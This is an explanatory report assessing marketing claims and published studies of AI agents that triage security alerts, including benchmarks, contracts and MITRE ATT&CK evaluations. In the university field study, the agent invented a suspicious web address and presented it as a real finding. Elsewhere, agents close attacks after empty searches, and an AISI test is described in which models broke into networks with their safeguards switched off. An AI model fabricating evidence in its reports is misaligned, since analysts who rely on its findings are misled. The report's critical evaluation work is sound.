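Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, told Help Net Security that "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything, because vendors leave out the baseline, the conditions and the method of measurement. An average also mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 alerts take an analyst 10 minutes each and the other 10 take an hour, for an average of 15 minutes. If a product cuts the easy ones to a minute and does nothing for the hard ones, the average falls to 6.9 minutes. The vendor can advertise investigations that are 54% faster, although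 the hard alerts, which are the most likely to involve an attacker, still take an hour each.

Many of these figures come from asking customers. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey published by the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 72% of teams already using AI cut investigation time by at least a quarter. That percentage is based on about 100 teams, since 40% of the 250 respondents used AI. The teams estimated the savings themselves, and people who chose a product may remember their earlier investigations as slower than they were.

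Speed also doesn't measure whether the verdict was right. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) illustrates this with the 3CX breach of 2023, in which attackers hid malicious code in a genuine update to a business phone program. A product could judge such an update harmless within seconds because it came from a known supplier.

CrowdStrike calculated its estimate of 40 hours a week by multiplying the average number of alerts that Charlotte AI triages by five minutes, the time its own MDR team estimated for each. At that rate, 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts a week.

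That calculation assumes that an analyst would have examined every alert and now examines none, and neither assumption is safe. TechSpective (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute study in which most SOCs fail to investigate the majority of their alerts, though the study's sponsor, Crogl, sells a product for this problem. Suppose a team used to examine half of the 480 alerts, which took 20 hours, and now spends two minutes reading each of the product's 480 verdicts, which takes 16 hours. It saves four hours a week instead of 40. All its alerts now get examined instead of half, which may be worth more than the hours, but the advertisement promised a different benefit. The calculation can also understate the savings, since a customer's less experienced analysts may need more than five minutes per alert.

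The figures on Charlotte AI's current sales page have a weaker basis. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* advertises 70% less manual effort in investigations and 90% less incident response time, and attributes both to customers' own assessments in case studies. It also repeats the 98% figure from 2025, with the same definition.

### Customer adoption

Adoption figures for AI in the SOC vary widely. Gartner put adoption of AI SOC agents at 1 to 5% in 2025. Kohgadai's 2026 survey found 40% of respondents running AI in their SOC. Torq reports that 94% of organisations use it "in some capacity".

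These figures needn't conflict, because using AI in some capacity is much broader than using a product that investigates alerts, and could include using a chatbot to draft reports. In Torq's own survey, 97% were confident that AI could handle triage, but only 35% used it for that. A seller can also count interest as use. In Kohgadai's survey, another 56% were evaluating or piloting AI, so a less careful writer could have claimed that 96% had "adopted or were exploring" it.

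The number of customers who have switched a feature on is also a poor measure of use. CrowdStrike gives qualifying customers free access to Charlotte AI, with 50 credits a month, and some of them will try it only once. A customer's logo proves little either, because CrowdStrike's standard terms allow it to display a customer's name and logo unless the customer objects, though it may not imply that the customer uses or endorses any particular product.

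Adoption rates don't measure how much buyers benefit from the products. According to The Hacker News (2026), a survey of roughly 200 SOCs for the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report found that only about 10% rated the value of their AI as excellent. Rapid7 found that 97% of respondents had positive outcomes, but that is a much lower standard. A product that saves one analyst ten minutes a day meets it, even if the product can't work autonomously.

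### Stalled pilots and promised futures

Chuvakin and Rochford's 2026 report on these claims drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, practitioners' comments on Reddit and Discord, and interviews with security chiefs and detection engineers who run AI SOC tools, according to Help Net Security. They found that many deployments get stuck in what they call "pilot purgatory". A successful trial leads to a small deployment in which the product gathers context and writes summaries while analysts keep making the decisions, and the customer never extends it to riskier work.

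Demonstrations help explain why a trial can go so well. Chase Theodos, a threat detection engineer at C3 Integrated Solutions, said that autonomous investigation and response is the capability vendors show most often and the one that is least reliable in live conditions. In a demonstration, the alerts are clean, the logs are complete and the attack follows a simple sequence. Real incidents often involve gaps in the logs and employees who do odd things for good reasons. Theodos singled out disabling accounts and isolating machines as risky to automate, because AI struggles to tell an attack from legitimate but unusual behaviour.

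Gartner has made a similar complaint. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) reports that the firm's 2026 Hype Cycle, a chart of how expectations of technologies rise and fall, places AI SOC agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", with many vendors giving oversimplified demonstrations. Dropzone AI, a seller that Gartner lists as a sample vendor, drew the same lesson. Its *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) notes Gartner's repeated warnings about agent washing and its advice to run a rigorous pilot before paying a premium.

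Chuvakin and Rochford's main charge is that marketing in this field is "prophetic rather than technical", meaning that most claims describe a future state, such as replacing analysts, as if it were a present capability. When the product falls short, vendors most often answer that the buyer isn't ready for AI, resists change or needs time to build trust. Chuvakin and Rochford compare this to *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study of how believers hold on to a prediction after events contradict it.

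Some marketing fits the description. UnderDefense's *8 Things AI SOC Vendors Promise* (2026) offers buyers a 15-question readiness test and warns that AI will amplify the weaknesses of those who score below 7. Yet UnderDefense also admits that "autonomous" usually means handling known threats within defined parameters. In the headline, UnderDefense promises a test against more than 500 real incidents, but the article reports no results from one. Torq says that limited visibility, not limited capability, holds AI back, though it blames the tools for this more than the buyers.

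A vendor that blames the buyer is sometimes right, because no product can investigate a login without access to the login records. But it matters whether the vendor stated that condition before the sale. A customer can test the claim "Closes 90% of false phishing reports if it can read the mail logs." If the vendor mentions the mail logs only after the product has failed, no result could count against the claim.

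Both authors have interests of their own. Chuvakin's employer sells a security operations platform, and the report's finding that many organisations are waiting for AI to arrive in the platforms they already have suits companies like Google. Rochford co-founded Aunoo AI and has worked with two vendors in this market. Besides the report with Daylight, he and Bhajanka, another former Gartner analyst, wrote a buyer's guide in partnership with Prophet Security. That guide, *The Hype-Free CISO's Guide to Testing an AI SOC Solution*, advises buyers to ask whether a product gives reliable verdicts and will keep doing so. These ties don't make the criticism wrong, and it is unusual for people who have them to publish it.

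The evidence is thinner than the list of sources suggests. The joint report's two main case studies, a large European company and a US conservation charity with one security worker, appear to be the same two that Rochford's report with Daylight describes. At the European company, an AI-driven MDR service automated phishing triage within weeks and forced a reorganisation. The charity got deeper investigations for about half the cost of its previous service. Both cases are successes, and both customers concluded that AI should detect and investigate while people respond. Interviews like these can show that stalled pilots exist, but not how common they are.

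The report also found that some teams had done better with a general-purpose language model and their own internal documents than with vendors' products. In Kohgadai's survey, however, 46% of teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security would like teams to buy tools instead of building them, but Chuvakin and Rochford heard from only a few teams that had done better without vendors' products.

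One test in the report deserves less weight than it has received. In a widely cited Reddit thread, a practitioner described giving a language model 348 known false positives and one planted attack. The model was right 71% of the time and missed the attack. Recall can hardly be measured with a single attack, because a tool that catches nine attacks in ten would still miss it one time in ten. Closing every alert as a false positive would have scored 99.7%. The story probably goes back to an experiment by Scanner.dev (2025), a company that sells log search software, in which an AI agent investigated 348 alerts already known to be false positives. The company built the agent itself on a general-purpose model, and models have improved a great deal since then.

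### Advertisements, documentation and contracts

A vendor describes the same product in advertisements, technical documentation and a contract, and different people at the customer read each one. CrowdStrike writes on its sales page that Charlotte AI "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed". It explains in the FAQ further down the page that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. Its prebuilt agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations until an authorised member of the customer's security team configures and approves something more.

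So "acts" describes what a customer can set the product up to do. If an intruder signs in to the payroll clerk's account on the day after installation, Charlotte AI may correctly identify the login as malicious, but it won't disable the account unless somebody has already built a workflow to do so. CrowdStrike doesn't conceal this. It promises on its sales page that the product stays under the customer's control, and it used the phrase "bounded autonomy" in the launch announcement. Still, an executive who reads only the headline will expect the product to do more on the first day than it will.

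The contract promises much less than either. Under CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions*, the customer agrees that the company does not guarantee it will find all threats and is not responsible for those it misses. CrowdStrike does warrant that a product will run without "Error", defined as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the product's technical documentation describes. If CrowdStrike breaches that warranty, it can try to fix the fault or end the licence and refund the unused part of the fee. With narrow exceptions, its total liability is limited to the fees for the product and excludes lost profits and lost data.

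Under another clause, the agreement supersedes all earlier proposals and communications on the subject. A customer who bought Charlotte AI because of the 98% figure would therefore struggle to enforce it under the contract unless it also appeared in the order or the documentation. Customers may compare the product with others for internal use, but they may not publish performance data about it. Orders also can't be cancelled. A customer who measured 85% agreement could decline to renew but couldn't publish the result to warn other buyers.

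Disclaimers like these are common in software contracts and don't show that Charlotte AI works badly. No honest vendor could guarantee to find every threat, and a large customer may negotiate different terms. CrowdStrike's standard terms do mention a separate limited warranty, as an exception, that customers of Falcon Complete, the service with human analysts, can sign. They contain no such provision for Charlotte AI's verdicts.

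Microsoft puts more of its warnings in the documentation. In a sales brochure, it says that Security Copilot, its family of AI assistants and agents for security work, speeds up the entire incident response process. In small print, it adds that AI can deliver inaccurate information and that checking it is important. It also cites projected savings for a fictional company, taken from a study of its Defender products that it commissioned from Forrester.

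In an application card covering the product's uses and limits, Microsoft warns that Security Copilot's output may be inaccurate, incomplete or outdated. It tells users to verify responses before acting, and cautions that relying on them too much could lead to missed threats. Customers remain responsible for reviewing outputs and validating decisions. Microsoft describes agents in the card as a way to "augment human expertise, not replace" it.

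That advice is hard to reconcile with an agent that closes alerts by itself. In its Q&A for the public preview of its agents, Microsoft says that three of them "autonomously" triage alerts and may resolve them. The same document tells customers to review an agent's decisions before acting on its outputs. Customers who follow this instruction for every closed alert lose most of the time the agent saved. Microsoft has since released the phishing agent for general use, but the broader warnings in the application card still apply to it.

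Reviewing an agent's work is also difficult. At the preview stage, the map of an agent's steps showed only each step's title and details such as its duration, and Microsoft suggested that users infer the step's purpose from the title. Microsoft's own product and research team evaluated each agent in the private preview, with some input from customers.

Microsoft says that none of the agents takes an action that can't be undone, since an analyst can easily reopen an alert. But reopening an alert doesn't undo what an attacker did while it was closed. If the agent closes the alert about the payroll clerk's account on Monday and somebody reopens it on Friday, the intruder has had four days to redirect the salaries.

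### Claims narrow enough to test

Some vendors do make claims that a customer can check. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that autonomously contains "high-confidence identity threats" in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Identity threats are attacks that use someone's account, like the one on the payroll clerk. The claim specifies what the agent does, which attacks it acts on and which platforms it covers.

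A buyer could spend an afternoon testing the claim that an agent locks compromised accounts. The buyer would create 20 accounts, sign in to them as an attacker would, and record how many the agent locks and how quickly. Wrong lockouts wouldn't need a test, because employees would complain about them.

The weak point is "high-confidence", because Blackpoint can choose how confident the agent must be. Suppose attackers take over 100 of a customer's accounts in a year, and the agent locks 30 of them plus one innocent user's account. It acts alone, and 97% of the accounts it locks are compromised (its precision), but it catches only 30% of the compromised accounts (its recall), and people still have to find the other 70. The buyer needs to know both figures, because raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and worsens recall.

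In Help Net Security, Chuvakin proposed a mean time to verdict of seven minutes for account hijacking alerts in Amazon's cloud as a model for such claims. A buyer could hold a vendor to a claim that specific, though it covers only speed. In a fuller version, the vendor of an agent like Blackpoint's might promise that it will lock at least 80% of hijacked Microsoft 365 accounts within five minutes of the first suspicious login, with no more than one wrong lockout a month per 1,000 users. A buyer can check those numbers in a trial and then write them into the order, where a clause cancelling earlier promises would not remove them.

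## What studies of AI security agents have measured

A buyer can check a narrow claim in a trial, but few SOCs see enough real attacks in a month to measure how many a product misses. Published studies can use hundreds of attacks. Some studies measure how people perform with a product's help, while others measure an agent that reaches its verdict alone. A claim that a product needs no supervision requires evidence about the agent alone, but vendors sometimes support it with results from people who used the product.

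### Analysts with and without Dropzone AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports an experiment on 148 analysts who worked in SOCs or incident response. The Alliance is a not-for-profit organisation that promotes good practice in cloud security. The researchers randomly gave some analysts Dropzone AI, a product that investigates alerts, and the rest two conventional tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Each analyst investigated two simulated alerts. One concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud, and the other failed Microsoft logins that suggested credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites.

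Analysts using Dropzone AI took 58 minutes on the first alert, compared with 105 for unassisted analysts (45% faster), and 30 minutes on the second, compared with 78 (61% faster). The Alliance also reported that they were 22 to 29% more accurate. Those figures are percentage points, since Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives a rise from 68% to 97% on the first alert and from 63% to 85% on the second. Virtualization Review gave the unassisted analysts' accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. Dropzone's figures are probably right because they match the Alliance's headline.

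Random assignment makes this better evidence than a customer survey, because people who already liked AI couldn't choose the AI group. But the study covered only "escalated alert investigations where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". In the payroll example, that work starts when the Tier 2 analyst is already looking at the login. An hour per alert is also far longer than the few minutes triage usually takes.

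The study did not measure the product's accuracy without analysts, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether removing the analysts would be safe. The assisted group could have reached 97% if the product's own verdicts were right 80% of the time and analysts corrected most of its mistakes. Removing the analysts would then be dangerous. The group could also have reached 97% if the product was right every time and a few analysts wrongly overruled it, in which case removing them would be harmless.

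Analysts who used the product and those who did not were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review took this as a sign that the assisted analysts did not overrely on the product, but confidence is a poor measure of overreliance. A proper test would include alerts that the product got wrong and count how many analysts followed it.

Dropzone AI states on its blog that it commissioned the study, and the Cloud Security Alliance credited the report to both organisations. Yet Dropzone called the study "independent" in its press release and promises "No vendor spin" on its download page, *Beyond the Hype*. The press release also described the company's product as "autonomously handling routine Tier 1 alert triage", which the experiment did not test.

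### An Amazon agent working alone

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reaches its verdict without human involvement. All five authors work at Amazon Web Services, and the agent is their own. They took 129 patterns from past security incidents, removed customers' details and replayed them in test accounts in Amazon's cloud. A language model wrote variations, which security engineers checked. This produced 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious.

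The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, wrongly judging 85 to be malicious. The detection rate agrees with the paper's results by attack type, but those results imply about 100 wrong verdicts on harmless cases, or a rejection rate of 69%. The paper's figures for the agent's thoroughness are also inconsistent. The paper gives 68.4% as the overall share of attack cases in which the agent found at least five facts that were not in the alert, which is impossible if the highest share for any one attack type is 61.2%, as the paper also reports.

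The paper presents a human baseline alongside the agent's results, in which Tier 2 analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. It cites only "SOC operational data" for these figures and doesn't state whose SOC this was, how many analysts worked there, or how anyone learned which attacks they had missed. Nothing suggests that the analysts saw the same cases as the agent. The test therefore shows that the agent missed few of these attacks, but not that it did better than people would have.

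The benchmark's mix of cases also makes the agent's malicious verdicts look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. Attacks made up 60% of the benchmark, so about 84% of those verdicts were right. In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attacks, an agent with the same error rates would catch 9.7 attacks and raise 264 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its malicious verdicts would be right. It could still be useful for triage because it would close 726 alerts a day, though it would miss about 108 attacks a year. If it also disabled accounts on its own verdict, it would lock out innocent users throughout the day.

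The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it rejected only 47.8% of false alarms. It worked from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account, which doesn't record what programs do inside a machine. A better model would still lack that information, but more logs might supply it.

### Five ways to run one model

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of alert triage. Two of its four authors work at Virginia Tech, one at North Carolina State University and one at Google, which sells a security operations platform. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working log system. An agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to an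 attack.

All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had access to the same logs, but they organised the work differently. The counts below follow from the paper's published results.

| Approach | How it works | Attacks missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
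| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Asks itself checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |

Results were best with the simplest approach and worst with the one that used the most computing. The model became less accurate when it reviewed its own work. With Self-Refine, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

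Missed attacks often followed a search that found nothing. Suppose an agent looks for other activity by a payroll clerk's account but types the account name in the wrong format. The log system returns no records, and the agent takes this as a sign that nothing happened. When ReAct's searches all came back empty, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. On harmless alerts, empty searches changed the dismissal rate by less than three percentage points in any approach, so the harm was almost entirely in missed attacks.

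Dismissing an alert without any records can look like good judgement because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations with no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. *APTInvestBench* (2026), another test of unattended investigation, warns agents in its instructions that an empty lookup doesn't prove an alert is a false positive.

The five approaches missed attacks in 602 investigations, and empty searches don't explain all of them. In about two-thirds of those investigations, the agent had found some records but still dismissed the alert.

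### What the proposed method changed

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system of several agents. A strategist plans the searches and commits to a verdict. An adversary, which can't see the strategist's reasoning, challenges the verdict using only the evidence. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. The system escalates an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing counts as a gap.

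AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that a perfect system would have sent. AIDA made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. An investigation cost about 11 cents, compared with 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

On a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks, the strategist working alone caught 50, as many as the full system. Adding the debate with the adversary and judge reduced false alarms from five to one. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore probably came from the strategist's rules for gathering and recording evidence rather than from the debate, though the researchers didn't test each rule separately.

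The sample was also easier than its size suggests. Two alert rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have written that script without knowing which alerts were attacks, and it would fail on a network where harmless visitors cause such errors. But a high score on this sample mostly shows that a system can recognise website scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts about scanning for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is usually much more serious than a scan.

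A second scenario had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts are too few for a reliable estimate of recall. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as a tool to support analysts and recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

### An agent in a working SOC

Tests that replay attacks leave out much of what analysts know about their own organisation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes putting an agent, called the Companion, into the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students took jobs there as Tier 1 analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork and built the agent around the work they saw. The researchers work at the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida, a cybersecurity organisation. The US National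 Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research supported the study.

The Companion gathers evidence, drafts a report and proposes a verdict. It can read the systems of the security operations center (SOC) but can't change them, so an analyst makes every decision. It mostly used a small language model running on a computer inside the SOC, so the university's data stayed on its network.

The study covered 108 tickets, or cases, that six experienced analysts chose to run through the Companion. The analysts reused some or all of its text on 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 72. On another 29, either the analyst or the Companion was uncertain, and on the remaining seven they disagreed.

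Most of the uncertain verdicts came from the Companion, which labeled 40 tickets uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same alert, for a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service might indicate an intruder on a company network, but on this network it was usually part of a student's project. The Companion had no way to look up that context, which the analysts already knew.

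In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion labelled the activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Six were matters of judgement, such as how to classify traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The seventh was a plain error by the Companion, which reported that a known data-stealing program was on the university's computer when the alert had only included a reference link to a sample of it.

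On one ticket, the Companion also invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. The Companion also made two mistakes in using a tool, but those produced visible errors. The researchers found only one invented detail in 108 tickets, but a product running without an analyst could disable an account because of one.

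The published counts also allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without the analysts. The Companion labeled 38 tickets benign, and analysts closed all of them as benign. Letting it close those tickets alone would have removed about a third of the work, with no mistakes that the analysts noticed. It labeled another 30 tickets malicious, but analysts downgraded 8 of them, so acting on those labels without review would have led to more mistakes.

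The 38 correct closures are weaker evidence than they look. The analysts had read the Companion's report before deciding, and they chose which tickets to give it. Also, an agent that wrongly closed one ticket in 20 would still close 38 without an error about one time in seven.

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, based on the analysts' own recollections of how long tickets took without it. Analysts hardly used it until the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The screenshots let analysts check a finding without repeating the search, and in the last four weeks of the study they used the Companion on almost half of the SOC's tickets.

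### Newer models and harder tasks

GPT-4.1 and the Companion's small models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their mistakes don't show the limit of what AI can do. The same caution applies to the benchmark with the lowest scores, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026). It gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and told them to flag the exact time of every malicious event, with no alert or hint to start from. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every attacker tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

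Kumar is co-founder and chief executive of Simbian, as MSSP Alert reported in *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Simbian sells AI agents for SOCs, so it gains if buyers conclude that a model alone is not enough. In SecurityBrief US, the company argued that models need a "sophisticated harness", meaning software around the model, and claimed 95% accuracy for its own system. That figure comes from customers' networks, not the benchmark, so it is not comparable with the 3.8%.

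Simbian also published a much higher score for the same model. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense* reports that Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. The difference probably comes from averaging by tactic. If an attack leaves records of 1,000 file-copying events and 10 password-theft events, and a model flags 20 of the first and 9 of the second, it has found 2.9% of the events but an average of 46% per tactic. Neither score measures the share of attacks missed, because finding even a few of an intruder's traces is enough for an analyst to detect the intruder.

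An agent's score depends on the task at least as much as on the model. In Simbian's 2025 benchmark, older models completed 61 to 67% of the investigation tasks when starting from an alert, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. The score also depends on the scoring method. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of questions correctly on easy tasks, but no model answered every question correctly in more than 8 of 25 scenarios. A model with an 87% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten questions in a scenario right about one time in four.

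Newer models have done far better on guided investigations. In *Beyond Success Rate*, which lists no affiliations, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public exercise that the log software company Splunk released in 2017. Players search the logs of an imaginary company to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. Making more tool calls didn't guarantee a better score. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73%, while Fable 5 made 309.

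The models may have seen the answers in training, because the exercise is old and public. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked the questions without providing the logs or tools. Opus 4.8 still scored 50%, so its 93.9% partly reflects memory. Fable 5 scored only 14.6% without the logs, so it must have found most of the answers by investigating.

Even so, answering these questions is easier than working unattended. Each question reveals that there is something to find, and the model gets a hint after a wrong answer. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers also supplied the answers to earlier ones. The exercise has no harmless alerts to dismiss, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

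Kassianik and colleagues ran three GPT-5.6 models once before and once after OpenAI verified their account, and each model scored 12 to 14 points lower the second time. They don't know whether the verification caused the drop. A security product that depends on an outside model could similarly get worse even if the vendor doesn't change its own software.

### Late-2026 tests of defence

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) tested triage with Google's Gemini 4. The detection software flagged 127 of the 209 attacks in the test environments. A fixed policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, for instance because an alert had a very high risk score. Only the other 25 depended on that verdict.

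Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that belonged to attacks, but it lost none of the attacks because each had another alert that stayed open. A vendor could truthfully advertise that triage lost no attacks, and a critic could truthfully cite the 109 wrong closures. Both claims would omit that the fixed policy kept most of the attacks from being lost, and that 82 attacks never raised an alert, so no triage product could have caught them.

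The evidence on responding to attacks is more favourable to autonomy. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system tested on live networks that included industrial equipment. Fixed rules dealt with obvious threats, and a language model handled cases that required linking evidence from several machines. The model was able to contain attacks that the rules could not, without weakening the defence against simpler ones. This result suggests that some attacks require an AI agent, although the need for speed alone does not.

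Government testing has concentrated on attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates the most advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. An agent that can navigate an unfamiliar network probably has much of the skill needed for an investigation. But a test of attack contains no harmless alerts, so it can't measure how often the agent would mistake harmless activity for an attack. None of the studies listed on AISI's blog by late November 2026 tested alert triage.

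In July 2026, AISI also used several frontier models for defence, having them search its own research platform for insecure settings. All of them found problems worth fixing. AISI noted that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. The UK government ran a related pilot in which teams used AI to look for weaknesses in public-sector code, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. The government's account, *When AI leaves the lab*, cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

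The most recent public scores for a defensive skill are for finding and repairing flaws in code. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated in November, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon with about 78% each. These scores show that current models do useful defensive work on their own, but repairing code is a different task from deciding which of 1,000 alerts to close.

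### Commercial products working unattended

No public study appears to have compared competing commercial products on the same alerts with nobody checking the products' verdicts.

| Study | Who ran it | What it tested | Who reached the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | A not-for-profit, commissioned by Dropzone AI | One commercial product, two alerts | Analysts |
| Begimher and colleagues | Amazon Web Services | Its own agent, 794 cases | The agent |
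| Tsegai and colleagues | Two universities and Google | Six research designs, 1,247 alerts | The agent |
| Banstola and colleagues | A university and Cyber Florida, with federal funding | One research agent, 108 real tickets | Analysts |
| Chona and colleagues | Simbian | Five general-purpose models, 26 attack campaigns | The model |

Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent measured how analysts performed with the agent's help. Testing laboratories that compare commercial products mostly score how well the products detect and block attacks. Customers can compare two products by running them on the same alerts, but contracts such as CrowdStrike's forbid them from publishing the results.

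The computing for an independent test would be cheap. At AIDA's 11 cents per alert, running one system on all 1,247 alerts in the Tsegai study would cost about $136. The tester would mainly need realistic logs from an attack whose every step is known, and vendors' permission to publish how many of those steps their products missed.

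## What the MITRE ATT&amp;CK Evaluations measure and how vendors use them

MITRE, a US not-for-profit organisation that runs cybersecurity programmes, some of them for the government, does have vendors' permission to publish its test results. It imitates a known group of attackers on a network it has built, records what each vendor's product detects and blocks, and posts the results online. Most of the products are EDR software. Vendors quote the results as "100%" detection or protection, and some cite them as proof that a product works autonomously. The percentages are often defensible once a buyer knows what was counted, but the tests provide much less evidence about autonomy.

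### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do, based on reports of real attacks. It groups their actions by tactic, the attacker's aim, and by technique, the way of achieving it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on company networks. In the payroll example, stealing passwords is a tactic and a password spray is one technique for doing it. ATT&CK also has an entry for the inbox rule that hides the bank's replies.

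The catalogue includes actions that aren't necessarily attacks. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands, which may be completely normal. A product that raised an alert for every catalogued action would catch many attacks, but it would also flag so much normal activity that it would be unusable.

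### One evaluation, step by step

In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE prepares a round of evaluations. Its intelligence staff choose a real group of attackers and break the group's past attacks into steps. Developers then write tools that imitate the group's and plan a complete intrusion into the test network. Other staff work out what traces each action leaves and what a product ought to detect.

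Vendors volunteer for the test and pay for it. They learn in advance which attackers MITRE will imitate and receive a list of techniques that might come up. Lex Crumpton, MITRE's technical lead for the test, told Dark Reading that vendors don't know which of those techniques her team will choose. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) still calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test".

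Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, writes that vendors' engineering teams spend months preparing for the evaluations and often enter a specially tuned version of the product, known as "MITRE Mode". He also writes that in 2023 many vendors loaded a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool into their products' threat data. Chelmo, who works in product marketing at Exabeam, names no vendor, so the accusation is hard to check. But even an honest vendor has far longer to prepare for the attack than a customer would.

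MITRE carries out the attack in small actions called substeps and categorizes each product's response. The example in the table comes from Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024), a participant's explanation of the method.

| Category | What the product reports | When an intruder runs the password-stealing tool Mimikatz |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that meets MITRE's criteria | No usable alert |
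| General | Who did something suspicious, what, when and where | A suspicious command ran |
| Tactic | Also why | The command was an attempt to steal passwords |
| Technique | Also how | It read them from the memory of a Windows security process |

A fifth category, "not applicable", covers substeps that MITRE couldn't complete or that ran on a system the product doesn't support.

In the 2024 round, a vendor whose product missed something could change the product's settings or detection rules and repeat the step on an optional fourth day. MITRE labels such results "configuration change". Suppose a product detects 60 of 80 substeps on the first attempt, and the vendor then writes rules that catch the other 20 on a second run. The product now scores 100%, but a customer facing a new attack should expect something closer to 75%. Palo Alto Networks makes the same point, arguing that real security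 teams can't retry the same attack. According to Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's website showed the post-change results by default, and readers had to untick a box to see the first attempt.

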